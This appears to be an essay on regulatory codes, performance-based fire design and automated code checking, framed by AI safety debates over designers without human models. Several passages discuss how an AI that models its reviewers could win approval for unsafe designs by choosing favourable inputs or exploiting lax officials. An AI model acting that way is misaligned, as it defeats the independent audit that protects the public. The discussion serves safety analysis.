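# Regulatory Codes and Technical Standards as Institutional Knowledge in Engineering Design

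## What a restricted designer is and how rules enter an engineering task

Regulatory codes and technical standards are the written rules that govern what engineers may build and sell. They specify, for example, how wide a staircase must be, how much pressure a boiler must hold, and what evidence a company must gather before it markets a drug. Committees, agencies and legislatures write these rules, officials interpret them, and inspectors and courts enforce them. Even a bridge that would last a century is of little use to its owner if no authority will approve it for traffic.

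Engineering tasks include rules made by people, which is a problem for one line of thinking in AI safety. Some researchers have proposed AI systems that would solve hard engineering problems while knowing little or nothing about people and institutions. Such a system is a restricted designer. Its appeal rests on the idea that engineering is mostly about physics and materials, so a system could be very good at it without knowing about us.

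### The case for leaving people out

The usual starting point is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant observed that most practical safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) relied on human models. AGI is roughly a system that can reason across most domains as well as people can, and a human model is anything inside an AI system that predicts what people believe, want, approve or do. Researchers have a good reason to use human models, since nobody knows how to write down what people want and a system might instead learn it from what they say, do and approve. But approval is only a proxy, because people approve of what looks good to them in the time they have, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

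Suppose an AGI is asked to design a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data for a made-up city and then for some much stranger ones. Each time the output looks sensible and comes with metrics and arguments in its favour. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, whether the operators should now give it the real city depends largely on whether the system contains a model of the people reading its output. Without such a model, it could have won their approval only by designing decent transit or by luck, but with one, it could also have done so by working out what they like to see. In that case, the operators cannot tell from the output alone how it won their approval.

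Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Write *G* for "the design is good" and *A* for "the judges approve it":

$$P(G\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A\mid G)\,P(G)+P(A\mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

The key term is $P(A\mid \neg G)$, the chance that a bad design gets approved. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all candidate designs are good, and the judges approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has about an 82% chance of being good. If the designer knows the judges well enough to get 80% of bad designs approved, that chance drops to about 53%, barely above the 50% chance before review.

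The operators have lost an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the audit to an exam, in which a student's score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but increasingly reflects skill at passing that exam if the student studied past papers. They state that their argument assumes a design that merely looks good is easier to produce than one that is good. Leaving out human models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because developers who debug a system until its output passes are also selecting for output that passes.

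They also worried that a good psychological model makes it easier to manipulate people, hide activity from them and find loopholes they overlooked. Bugs also get worse, because accidentally flipping the sign of an objective about human preferences is probably more harmful than doing the same to an objective about solving puzzles.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a concrete version under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Hubinger acknowledged that a model that stays within these limits might still build another that does not, and that a system that never thinks about people cannot help with the problem of aligning AI with them. But he thought the technical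 benefits could be enormous, and he mentioned protein folding, nanotechnology and curing major illnesses. A cure, however, reaches patients only after a drug regulator has approved it.

Today's leading language models are nothing like this. Their developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, which is close to the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion to train in computer-generated virtual environments to keep human models from forming by default.

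### What Shah thought it would cost

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, objected in comments on the 2019 essay and discussed the matter again with Garrabrant in a long conversation in 2021. Part of his objection was that people want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI system might do, and picking out that fraction takes a great deal of information. A system needs this information to be useful beyond a certain point, and once it has it, it understands people fairly well, whether or not anybody meant to give it a human model. Shah used the same reasoning against the audit argument. A transit plan that passes the audit fits what people want, so the designer must have got some information about people from somewhere.

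Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this, granting that a puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it. A transit system is for human passengers, so the designer learns something about them from the problem statement alone.

Shah's other concern was oversight. Developers can grade a system on its results alone, or they can also grade the reasoning behind them. Grading the reasoning gives them a chance to catch a system that is going wrong before it does harm, but it also gives the system a lot of information about how its human graders think. Garrabrant pressed this last point, and Shah said he had not fully appreciated it before, though he still wanted the oversight. Garrabrant accepted that a system that has to discover how to reason without human guidance may end up reasoning in ways nobody can follow.

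Garrabrant's own argument had changed since 2019, and he now cared most about finding a line that overseers could police. He could imagine tools that detect whether a very capable system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had almost no hope of tools that distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. So he wanted the line to exclude all thinking about people, including the harmless kind. Neither he nor Shah expected the plan to work. Garrabrant thought it was neglected enough to deserve more attention, but Shah would not have put resources into it.

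They came closer to agreeing on where engineering belongs. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, and argued that the task mostly determines where the system falls, with physics near the bottom and marketing near the top. He guessed, using numbers he admitted making up, that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold and in a marketing system by 1%. For this reason, he was glad to see AI steered towards work like physics and engineering. Grouping engineering with physics seems right for a problem in fluid dynamics, but it is much less clear for a design that needs a fire marshal's approval.

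### From a committee's document to a permit

When the owner of a filling station wants to bury a new fuel tank, the engineer who designs the installation will encounter most of the basic terms used in regulation.

A standard for such tanks is a document in which a committee has agreed on how to build and install them. It is voluntary until a law or a contract requires it. A code is a set of technical requirements that has legal force because a government has adopted it. Van Gorp and Van de Poel (2008) note that Americans often make this distinction in *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, which follows Dutch engineers through four projects. A document with "code" in its title may still be a standard in this sense. The Life Safety Code, a widely used set of fire rules, comes from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, and is a standard until a government adopts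 it.

Governments often make a code or standard binding by reference, meaning the law names the document without reprinting it. The Illinois Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Fire Prevention and Safety* rules adopt the Life Safety Code this way. A line or two of regulation can make a whole book binding, so an engineer has to find the right edition of the book to know what the law requires.

A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement. In the European Union, for instance, directives set requirements for broad classes of product and refer to technical standards for the detail. If an engineer follows the European standard, the design is presumed to comply. The Office of the State Fire Marshal recognises a different method for certain kinds of building, a fire-risk index that can show that a building is equivalent to one that follows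 the Life Safety Code.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised organisation that a product or design meets the requirements. In Europe, organisations called Notified Bodies certify pressure vessels, and the designs they approve carry the CE mark. Our fuel tank might well come with a certificate of some kind.

Even with a certificate, the tank may go into the ground only if the authority having jurisdiction approves it. This authority is the official or body with legal power to interpret the code and approve or reject the design. The Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations' *State Fire Code* defines it broadly, as an organisation, an office or an individual. PEI, a trade association for the fuel-equipment business, points out that the authority for a buried tank could be the local fire marshal in one community and the state environmental agency in another. The engineer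 sends the authority a dossier of the drawings, analyses, test results and records that support the application. For the tank, it might include a site plan, the certificate, pressure-test results and a calculation showing that the tank will not float up when the ground is wet.

### Four conditions and three layers of knowledge

The tank has to meet four conditions to be built and stay in use, and they require different kinds of knowledge. Regulatory knowledge has three layers: the written text, the interpretation officials accept, and how the rule is enforced in practice.

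| Condition | For the fuel tank | Regulatory knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| It works physically | It holds fuel and bears the load above it | None; physics, materials and site data |
| It satisfies the written text | Its wall, vents and position match the adopted code | Written text |
| The authority approves it with its dossier | The fire marshal accepts the drawings and the evidence | Written text and accepted interpretation |
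| It survives later inspection and litigation | An inspector, or a court after a leak, finds no fault with it | All three layers, including enforcement in practice |

A design can meet one of these requirements and fail the next. A novel tank may work perfectly but break a rule its inventors didn't know about. Another tank may comply fully with the code, yet its approval may be delayed because the dossier lacks a test that the particular office reviewing it always asks for.

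Under local law, an approved design can still violate the code or prove defective. Under *Validity of permit* (2014), from Snohomish County, Washington, a permit does not count as approval of any violation of the construction codes. The building official can issue a permit based on the submitted documents, later require corrections to errors in them, and bar people from using a structure that breaks the rules. The City of Bend's *Validity of Permit* has nearly the same wording and adds the power to vacate a building. Under the City of Bakersfield's *Limitation on responsibility* (2002), the city also accepts no liability for structural or construction defects that result from how its staff administer the code, and applicants consent to this when they accept a permit. Getting the permit is therefore only part of the designer's problem.

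The written text of a code is the layer of regulatory knowledge that looks most like ordinary engineering data. A specification can list a minimum wall thickness next to the density of petrol, and a system can apply that minimum without information about who wrote it or why. If all regulatory knowledge were like this, a restricted designer could treat codes as a list of constraints and would have little difficulty with them.

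Van Gorp and Van de Poel count certifying organisations' interpretations as part of the rules, alongside legislation and standards. The engineers they studied needed these interpretations. One team was designing pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants, a mature field with many rules. European law required a risk analysis, but neither the law nor the European standards defined which accidents and loads to consider. The engineers usually turned to company standards, and where there were none they talked to the customer or asked the Notified Body for advice. 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical issues in engineering design*, a summary of the doctoral research behind these cases, adds that parts of the rules are inconsistent and ambiguous. Careful reading can't resolve an inconsistency, so someone has to know or ask which interpretation will be accepted.

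A case from the same research points the other way. A team designing an arched bridge in Amsterdam did not know exactly what the rules on working conditions during construction said. The engineers believed those rules were the contractor's responsibility, so they drew up the list of construction risks that the law required of them and went no further. This suggests that a designer can be ignorant of a whole body of rules if someone else on the project deals with it. The evidence is weak, though. It comes from a single case study of a preliminary design, and the team left the rules to the contractor because of a belief about who is responsible for what, which is itself a small piece of institutional knowledge (knowledge of how regulators, inspectors, courts, committees and firms decide and act).

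By the definition above, a system contains a human model if it predicts which reading of a rule an official will accept, what an inspector will overlook, or how a court will assign blame. The boundary for a restricted designer therefore seems to lie between the written text and predictions of how people will interpret or apply it, though this boundary is less clear where the text uses words like "adequate".

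The building official acts as an independent auditor, and approval is supposed to be evidence that the design is safe. A designer's permits give the public weaker evidence of safety if it has studied what the official approves instead of the code itself, much as an exam score is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of the material. Human firms can do this too.

This raises two questions. The first is whether a system can produce designs that comply in the full sense, meaning they get approved and stay in use, without institutional knowledge. The second is whether a system that needs this knowledge also gains handles from it. A handle is a way to change what an institution does that comes from knowing how the institution decides. Knowing that a fire marshal wants a pressure test in the dossier helps an engineer do honest work. A system could also learn a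 different kind of fact from the same records, such as which marshal never reads the test results.

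## Prescriptive and performance-based codes

A building code can regulate a staircase in two ways. A prescriptive requirement specifies the solution, such as a minimum width. A performance requirement specifies the result, such as that people can escape before smoke overcomes them, and lets the designer choose the solution. Most codes contain both.

For the stairs serving an office floor of 300 people, a designer following a prescriptive code can apply the width it specifies. Under a performance-based code, someone has to judge whether the stairs achieve the required result, so the designer may need to know much more.

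### Stairs by the width rule

American states and cities mostly base their building law on the International Building Code (IBC), a model code from a private body, the International Code Council. The council's training slides, *2021 IBC Means of Egress* (2023), explain how to size exit stairs. The designer multiplies the number of people by 0.3 inch, which gives a total width of 90 inches for 300 people. Two exits are normally enough for up to 500 people, so the designer could use two 45-inch stairs.

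Each stair must also be at least 44 inches wide, or 36 inches if it serves fewer than 50 people. If a fire makes any one exit unusable, at least half the required width must remain. Two 45-inch stairs just meet this condition. A 50-inch stair paired with a 44-inch one has more total width but fails, because losing the wider stair leaves 44 inches, which is one inch too little.

If the building has both sprinklers and an emergency voice alarm, the factor drops to 0.2 inch. The floor then needs 60 inches, or 30 per stair, but the 44-inch minimum still applies, so the equipment saves only one inch per stair. A designer called Mastro asked on the Building Code Forum whether sprinklers would reduce the minimum itself and was told they would not. The numbers also vary by place and edition. In Washington, the D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Means of Egress Sizing* allows the 0.2 factor with sprinklers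 alone. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code*, due in mid-October 2026, updates the number of people designers must assume in several kinds of space.

MeyerFire's *What is an exit capacity factor?* explains that the factor of 0.3 replaced an older method that measured exits in 22-inch units. A 44-inch stair, two of the old units wide, now serves 146 people. Two such stairs would serve 292, eight too few for this floor, so each stair needs the extra inch.

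A stair factor rests on judgments about how fast a crowd can use the stair, how long it has, and how much risk is acceptable, but the designer sees only the factor. Some values have even less support. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment concedes in its *Commentary for Building Code Clauses C1–C6 and Verification Method C/VM2* (2013) that codes around the world contain historic values with no technical basis. One of New Zealand's own values has little technical basis. A large space without sprinklers near a property boundary has to meet extra conditions if it holds more than 20 terajoules of fuel, ten times an earlier threshold. Officials had no direct way to calculate the new value and thought the old one poorly supported, so they chose one broadly comparable with British, American and Australian codes.

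In the United States, government representatives vote on the text of the IBC after public hearings. According to NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), members of this home builders' association sat on most of the committees that developed the latest edition. A restricted designer can size the stairs without knowing any of this. It needs an official's approval only for exceptions, such as counting fewer people than the code's tables assume or using a design the code does not prescribe.

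### Stairs by calculation

A designer taking the performance route compares two times. The available safe egress time runs from ignition until the fire would leave a person unable to escape. The required safe egress time runs from ignition until that person reaches safety. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *C Protection from Fire Verification Method C/VM2* (2025), New Zealand's official method for these calculations, requires the available time to be longer. It divides the required time into detection, notification, reaction and travel. For a floor where people may have to queue for the stairs, a simple version is:

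$$t_{\text{required}} = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{notification}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + \max(t_{\text{walking}},\, t_{\text{queue}})$$

The figures below are hypothetical. They assume the same two 45-inch stairs and treat people as safe once they have entered a stair enclosure.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Design fire | Medium growth; a fire model gives 480 s available | **Judgement**, then calculation |
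| Detection | 60 s | Calculation from the fire and the detectors |
| Notification | 30 s | Alarm specification |
| Reaction delay | 60 s | **Judgement** |
| Walking | 45 m at 1.2 m/s, or 38 s | Distance from the plans; speed is a **judgement** |
| Queue | 300 people, 0.8 per second on each stair, or 188 s | Widths from the plans; flow rate is a **judgement** |
| Margin | Available time at least 1.25 times required time | **Judgement** |

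The required time is 60 + 30 + 60 + 188 = 338 seconds. With the margin this becomes 423 seconds, so the design passes with almost a minute to spare.

If the reviewer thinks office workers take three minutes to leave their desks, the required time rises to 458 seconds, which is still below 480 but without the margin. A reviewer who wants a margin of 1.5 would also reject the original design, since it would need 507 seconds. A fast-growing fire might cut the available time to 300 seconds, and the design would then fail even if the detectors responded 20 seconds sooner. Walking speed does not matter here, because people walking half as fast would take 75 seconds, still much less than the time they spend queuing.

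Blocking one stair changes the result most. The queue then takes 375 seconds, the required time is 525 seconds, and the stairs that satisfied the American width rule fail. That rule allows for a lost exit by keeping half the width, but does not account for how long 300 people would take to use it. If no document specifies whether the performance calculation must include a blocked stair, the designer has to predict what the reviewer will want.

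A designer that knows its reviewers well could also work backwards from the result it wants. For each uncertain input, it could choose the most favourable value that the reviewers would accept. Each value might look reasonable on its own, but together they would let a floor that is too dangerous pass the calculation. An ordinary engineering firm could produce this version of the lost audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example.

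The calculation also contains another kind of human model, since a reaction delay is a prediction about what people do when an alarm sounds. I think this is less worrying, because a system can account for the minute people need to get up from their desks without modelling the official who reads its report.

### From objective to accepted solution

Performance codes try to connect the result the public wants to something a designer can check. Dimyadi and Amor, in *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, describe the New Zealand code as 35 technical clauses, each with functional requirements and performance criteria. For escape from fire, the layers are roughly these:

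- **Objective:** to safeguard people from an unacceptable risk of injury or illness caused by fire.
- **Functional requirement:** the building must give people a means of escape, with a low probability that anything unreasonably delays them on the way to safety.
- **Performance requirement:** escaping people must not meet more than set levels of carbon monoxide, heat and smoke.
- **Means of compliance:** the designer follows an acceptable solution, which is a set of prescriptive rules, or a verification method, which is an official calculation or test. An alternative solution is also possible, but the designer has to prove that it works, usually with an outside review.

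The layers become more definite from top to bottom, but unevenly. In the clauses on fire spreading to a neighbour's property, the functional requirement calls for a "low probability" of spread without giving a figure. The performance requirement limits the heat radiation reaching the boundary to 30 kilowatts per square metre, which any competent program can check. Someone had to judge that this limit makes the probability of spread low enough. Spinardi et al. (2016) ask whether fire safety can be rigorously quantified at all. If it can't, codes will always depend on judgements like this one.

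Canada keeps its prescriptive rules and publishes the reasons for them. Since 2005, its national model building code has linked each acceptable solution to objectives and functional statements. A rule on exit width, for example, serves the objective of fire safety through the function of getting people to a safe place in time. The code's publishers also issue an intent statement for each provision, which typically describes the chain of events the provision is meant to make less likely. In the exit-width example, exits that are too small could delay evacuation, which could lead to harm to people. The intent statements explain the code but are not legally part of it.

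A designer who departs from a Canadian rule must show that the alternative performs at least as well as the acceptable solution in the areas its objectives and functions identify. Intent statements help because they record information that a designer might otherwise have to get from officials. A restricted designer could read that a stair width is required to prevent delay, and conclude that a more attractive but slower staircase is not an acceptable substitute. The designer still would not know how much delay the original rule tolerates, because the phrase "limit the probability" has no number attached.

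### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure under a performance-based code was the rotting of leaky houses in New Zealand. The country's Building Act 1991 replaced local, mostly prescriptive bylaws with a national performance code, which required roofs and external walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Over the following years, builders put up tens of thousands of homes with smooth plaster-like cladding and, often, little or no roof overhang. Water got in around windows and joints, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the timber frames. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

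People still disagree about how much of this was the code's fault. One argument against the code is that a wall may not show leaks until years after the permit is issued. Councils and private certifiers had to decide in advance whether unfamiliar cladding would work, and many could not tell. In terms of the earlier formula, $P(A\mid\neg G)$ was high even without designers studying the reviewers. The political scientist Peter May argued in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) that New Zealand had given builders flexibility without enough accountability for results. His criticism applies more to the whole system around the code than to performance requirements themselves.

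The code's defenders can point out that some of the damage came through its prescriptive side. A 1995 timber standard permitted untreated, kiln-dried pine in wall frames, and the official acceptable solution for durability later cited that standard, so a builder could comply with the code and still produce a frame that rotted quickly once wet. An official inquiry led by Don Hunn in 2002 found failures across the industry, from drawings to site work and inspection. British Columbia also had a crisis of leaking, rotting apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, under a largely prescriptive code.

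I think the Canadian case is the strongest evidence. It shows that this kind of disaster can happen without a performance code, though it doesn't show that New Zealand's code was harmless. A vague requirement is probably most dangerous when the product is new and the reviewer cannot test it, and both were true in New Zealand.

### Fixing the scenarios in advance

New Zealand passed a new Building Act in 2004, largely in response to the leaky buildings, and a review of the whole code followed. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment reports that the review found the fire requirements unclear too. Engineers had no consistent approach, so they and the authorities argued over what the code implied and whether particular designs were safe. Performance codes are meant to encourage innovation, but these disputes were costly and led to more conservative designs and less innovation.

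The remedy came from structural engineering, where codes specify the winds, earthquakes and snow loads a building must withstand. A working group of officials and outside experts set out to specify fires in the same way. Practitioners tested a prototype, and the final method has ten scenarios, including a fire that blocks an exit, a smouldering fire, and a "challenging fire" in the locations that test the building most severely. A design must satisfy each scenario separately. Only a few scenarios require designers to compare the time available for escape with the time required, and many of the others can be satisfied by inspection or by installing a device such as a smoke alarm.

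The current edition, in force since July 2025, fixes many design details. It sets office occupancy at one person per 10 square metres, so 300 people means 3,000 square metres. It also specifies that a self-closing fire door stays open for three seconds per person when there is no queue, and that ordinary window glass falls out when the hot smoke layer averages 500°C, or earlier if the fire runs short of air. The available time only has to exceed the required time, which removes any argument over whether the margin should be 1.25 or 1.5. For our office floor, a restricted designer could read in the text much of what would otherwise be guesswork about reviewers.

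The engineer still has to decide which fire model to use and which spaces to model through a "fire engineering brief", a process of consulting the people with a stake in the design. The engineer should also agree on the number of cases with the building consent authority. If the occupancy table does not list an activity, the engineer uses the "nearest reasonable description". Anyone who assumes fewer people than the table gives must justify it to the authority.

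Even the fixed text can need interpretation. One paragraph waives two of the exposure limits where a floor has sprinklers and a fire could not expose more than 1,000 people, but it cites sub-paragraphs that do not exist. From the context, the two limits are almost certainly heat and visibility. Our floor would qualify if it had sprinklers, and visibility is usually the first limit a fire exceeds, so a designer who missed the error could badly underestimate the available time. A careful reader can work out the correct limits from the document, without knowing the official who will review the design.

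Australia also prescribes the scenarios, but it sets the acceptable level of safety by comparison. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method* (2022) requires a design to be at least as safe as one that follows the relevant prescriptive provisions. Suppose those provisions called for our 45-inch stairs and a designer wanted 40-inch ones that each pass 0.68 people a second. The queue would take 33 seconds longer to clear, so the designer would have to save 33 seconds elsewhere, perhaps with faster detectors. The reaction delay, one of the most arguable inputs, is the same in both designs and cancels out. But whatever judgement went into the prescriptive width carries over into the performance design, still unexplained.

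Six teams of Australian fire engineers tried the method on typical projects for the Society of Fire Safety's *SFS Fire Safety Verification Method Investigation* (2020), and all six saw a benefit in a framework for choosing scenarios. The trials are useful evidence of how the method works in design practice, but they cannot show whether people in the resulting buildings are safer. Serious fires are so rare that evidence about safety would take many years to collect.

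Fixed scenarios also work only for the kinds of buildings they were written for. New Zealand's method excludes hospitals, stadiums, tunnels, very large shopping malls and buildings more than 60 metres or 20 storeys high. It also treats any change to the specified inputs as an alternative solution. For these designs, the engineer must again agree scenarios and inputs with the people who will judge the result. These are the projects where an exceptionally capable designer would be most useful to an owner.

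## Checking building codes by machine, and the discretion of local officials

A program can multiply 300 people by 0.3 inch per person and compare the answer with the width of two stairs. Researchers in automated compliance checking have spent about 50 years trying to extend this kind of check to whole buildings. With a complete checker, a restricted designer could test its drawings without knowing anything about the official who issues the permit. Whether such a checker is possible depends on how much of the official's work is measurement rather than judgement.

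### From drawing to verdict

An automated check starts with a building model, a digital description in which walls, doors and stairs are separate objects with shapes and properties. Someone then interprets the rule by deciding which objects it covers, what it requires of them and which are exempt. A programmer or an AI system turns this interpretation into an executable rule, which is software that finds the objects in the model and measures them. Running it produces a verdict on each object.

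Ambiguity can enter at every step of checking even a simple rule, such as one requiring a car parking bay to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as an example. One architect may model a bay as a solid shape, another as painted lines, and a third as an object with its width typed in. The typed width may be out of date. A program that measures the shape avoids this error but needs a definition of length. On a floor that slopes at 25°, a bay 5.05 m long covers only about 4.6 m when seen from above, so a program that measures the floor plan would fail a bay that is long enough. If a column juts into the bay, none of the four measuring methods compared in the paper gives the right clear width.

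A more exact rule could settle some of these cases, but it would need terms such as "minimum-area bounding box" (the smallest rectangle that encloses a shape). The officials who know the rule's purpose often can't judge such wording, and programmers who understand it may not know what the officials intended.

### Where the 53% comes from

Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, found just over 3,800 separate requirements in five British documents relevant to the design of a local health centre. They judged that 53% of these could not become logical rules, mostly because a person would have to interpret them. This is the source of a common claim in the field that existing checkers cannot handle 53% of building requirements.

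This result is narrower than the usual claim. The five documents are about 5% of the British framework for healthcare buildings. Four are health service guidance, and the fifth, on access to buildings, belongs to the building regulations. None is a general code for offices or houses. The share of requirements that could become logical rules varied between documents, and was more than half in two of the five.

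Existing software may not be able to check all of that 53%. When the researchers tried one document in Solibri, a commercial checker, it could handle only 221 of 782 requirements, or 28%. (By coincidence, those 221 were also 53% of the requirements in that document that could become logical rules.) The software correctly found a treatment room and three consulting rooms that were too small. But when it checked corridor widths, it wrongly flagged some doors as inaccessible, and the researchers could only guess why. They warned that such hidden faults could also let a non-compliant design pass.

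Later papers have dropped some of these limits. *Using Machine Learning for Automated Detection of Ambiguity in Building Requirements* (Zhang and Ma, 2023) correctly credits the figure to the healthcare study, but reports that "up to 53%" of building rules are ambiguous. The abstract of *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking* (Zhang, Ma and Nisbet, 2023) presents the figure as the share of building requirements in general that people still have to check.

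That second paper also distinguishes ambiguity that regulators intended from ambiguity they did not. Unintended ambiguity comes from careless language, knowledge that the writers assumed readers would share, and the special demands of automated checking. Soliman-Junior and colleagues had already made a similar distinction. They call a requirement for a "safe and secure" children's play area naturally subjective, because nobody can measure safety and security directly and designers need some freedom to decide how to provide them. A requirement for "adequate sound insulation" is only artificially subjective, because another health service document gives acceptable noise levels in decibels.

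A restricted designer could handle the sound insulation requirement by finding the right document. For the play area, it would have to ask the reviewer what counts as safe and secure, or predict the answer, which requires a human model.

Some requirements that seem suitable for automated checking also leave the designer a choice. For example, the researchers classed as objective the requirement that "automatic movement-detected lighting should be considered in toilets and washrooms". A program can check whether the lights are there, but a designer who considered them and decided against them has arguably complied, and nothing in the building model would show that.

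A program that can't resolve an ambiguous rule could still recognise it and pass it to a person. Zhang and Ma labelled 464 sentences from two health building documents and judged 237 of them ambiguous, including one about the extra space that "special baths" may need. They trained simple text classifiers on these labels. The most accurate was right about 83% of the time. Another caught 99% of the ambiguous sentences, but about three in ten of the sentences it flagged were clear. These results depend on Zhang and Ma's own judgement of what is ambiguous. One of the documents was also in the healthcare study, so the 51% of sentences they judged ambiguous, though similar to that study's 53%, is not independent support for it.

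### What ARCHER automates

Anand and colleagues developed ARCHER, which uses language models to write programs that check whether designs meet requirements, at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. The team tested it on ten requirements derived from real codes of practice, although they describe the ten as hypothetical in an appendix and one applies only to motorcycle bays at 123 Smith Road. Others concern the clear width of stairs, the spacing of manholes along a sewer, and fire escape routes.

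For each requirement, the team had one building model for training and another for testing. Experts gave verdicts on 245 elements in the training models and 270 in the test models. All but one of the test models contain a trap that is absent from training, such as the sloping parking bay. There are five possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | For a car parking bay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No problem | At least 2.4 m by 4.8 m |
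| Fail | The design needs correcting | Smaller than that |
| Alert | The model needs correcting | Its type or floor name is not a recognised one |
| Manual check | A person must decide | 10 m or more in either direction |
| Not applicable | The rule exempts it | On level 1 or above |

The team measured how closely a program agreed with the experts. If $E_p$ is the set of elements on which the program gives a verdict and $E_x$ is the set on which the experts do, the accuracy is:

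$$A_\cup=\frac{\text{number of elements with matching verdicts}}{|E_p\cup E_x|}$$

Suppose the experts give verdicts on four bays, and the program matches them on three but misses the fourth. Its accuracy is 3/4, although every verdict it gave was right. This penalty is sensible because a checker that always misses narrow staircases is not much use.

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, however. A program that passes one dangerous stair out of ten scores 0.9, the same as a program that needlessly sends one good stair out of ten to a person. A "manual check" verdict also counts as correct if the experts chose it, so an accuracy of 0.9 does not mean the program can settle 90% of cases by itself.

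The team compared six ways of organising the work, each with four language models. In the simplest, a model writes the program from the requirement alone, without trying it on a building. In the full ARCHER set-up, one copy of the model plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the training building and reports where the program's verdicts differ from the experts'. This repeats for up to 30 rounds, and ordinary software fixes the order of the steps. Mean accuracy on the test buildings rose from 0.47 in the simplest set-up to 0.85 in the full one.

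Scores varied widely around this mean. With the full set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.98, DeepSeek's much cheaper v4-flash 0.95 and GPT-5.4 Mini about 0.91. The smallest system, a compressed model that ran on a single desktop machine, reached only 0.56. Sewer lines, stairs and escape routes were among the hardest requirements, because a program has to work out how several objects relate.

These are strong results for the better models, but the test is small. The rule on door heights has only seven test elements, so GPT-5.5's 0.86 on that rule is one error. The team also scored the best version of the program from each run. If they chose it by its test score, the results are somewhat inflated, because a city would have to choose a program without knowing the right answers for its next building.

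The more important limit is that human experts first wrote a "rule interpretation" for each requirement, a plain-language flow chart that fixes what the rule covers, who is exempt and when to call a person. They had already decided that a bay 10 m long is suspicious, and that the rule on motorcycle bays covers open parking, exempts covered parking, and leaves semi-covered parking to a human reviewer. Even the simplest set-up started from this document. The improvement from 0.47 to 0.85 is therefore in programming and geometry, because people had settled the questions of discretion before the machine began.

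Anand and colleagues acknowledge this and describe ARCHER as a collaboration between people and AI. They assume that the interpretations and verdicts reflect what the regulator meant, and they have not studied how reliably experts produce them. Their average cost of $4.59 per requirement with GPT-5.5 excludes the experts' time. ARCHER also treats each rule separately, so it would not detect contradictions between rules.

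This is mildly encouraging for a restricted designer, because once someone has written down an accepted interpretation, a system can apply it using facts about shapes and distances, without predicting what an official will think. But someone still has to write the interpretation, and a program built to agree with one group of experts will probably repeat their mistakes.

*Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking buildings against energy codes. The model extracts information from design files and sends it to COMcheck, which applies fixed rules. In one demonstration, a user asks how much lighting power a 500 m² bank may have, and the system returns 3,019 watts. Because COMcheck already contains an interpretation of the code, the language model has little room to introduce its own.

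Even there, a number can be ambiguous. Wan and colleagues note that the energy standard has separate American and metric editions, which give the same threshold as 25,000 square feet and 2,300 m². Since 25,000 square feet is actually about 2,323 m², a building of 2,310 m² would be above the metric threshold but below the American one. Their system can also search the text of a code and reason about it directly, but they found this less rigorous than using COMcheck. They evaluated the system through demonstrations and comparisons between language models, which is weaker evidence than ARCHER's comparison with expert verdicts.

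Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, try to automate more of the interpretation. They trained a small language model on 664 examples, each pairing a Singapore regulation with an outline of a checking program, and tested it on another 68. Given a regulation, the model produces an outline naming the functions a checker would need, and people fill in the working code. A second stage of training rewarded the model for matching the reference outlines, and brought its outlines up to 41% closer to them by one measure. This measures only how much the outlines resemble earlier programmers' work, so it doesn't establish whether a finished checker would judge a building correctly.

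The training pairs came from a real project in which people had already interpreted the regulations, so a model trained on them learns something about how that team reads Singapore's codes, as well as what the codes contain. A restricted designer could pick up this modest amount of institutional knowledge in the same way, through training data that looks purely technical.

### What the building official may decide

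Even a program that applied the code's text perfectly could not replace the building official, because the law gives the official powers that go beyond applying the text. The administrative chapter of the International Building Code sets out the usual American version of these powers, which states and cities often amend.

The building official may interpret the code and adopt policies that clarify how it applies. An interpretation must fit the code's intent and purpose, and a policy must not waive a specific requirement. For example, if the code requires a stair to be at least 44 inches wide, the official cannot interpret it to allow 43 inches.

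Officials also have a separate power to modify a requirement in an individual case. Suppose an owner wants to convert an old warehouse, and the only place for a new stair is a brick shaft with room for a width of 43 inches. The official may allow the narrower stair after finding that strict compliance is impractical, that the change fits the code's purpose, and that it does not reduce safety. The official could then lawfully approve a stair that an automated checker had correctly failed. The official may also accept materials and methods that the code does not mention if they are at least equivalent to those it does.

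Many provisions call for an "approved" product, agency or method, and the code defines "approved" as acceptable to the building official. A designer therefore can't determine from the code alone which products are approved, but might be able to from a list published by the local office.

An applicant who disagrees can usually go to a board of appeals and argue that the official has misread the code, that a provision does not apply, or that the proposed design is at least as good as what the code requires. Like the official, the board cannot waive requirements.

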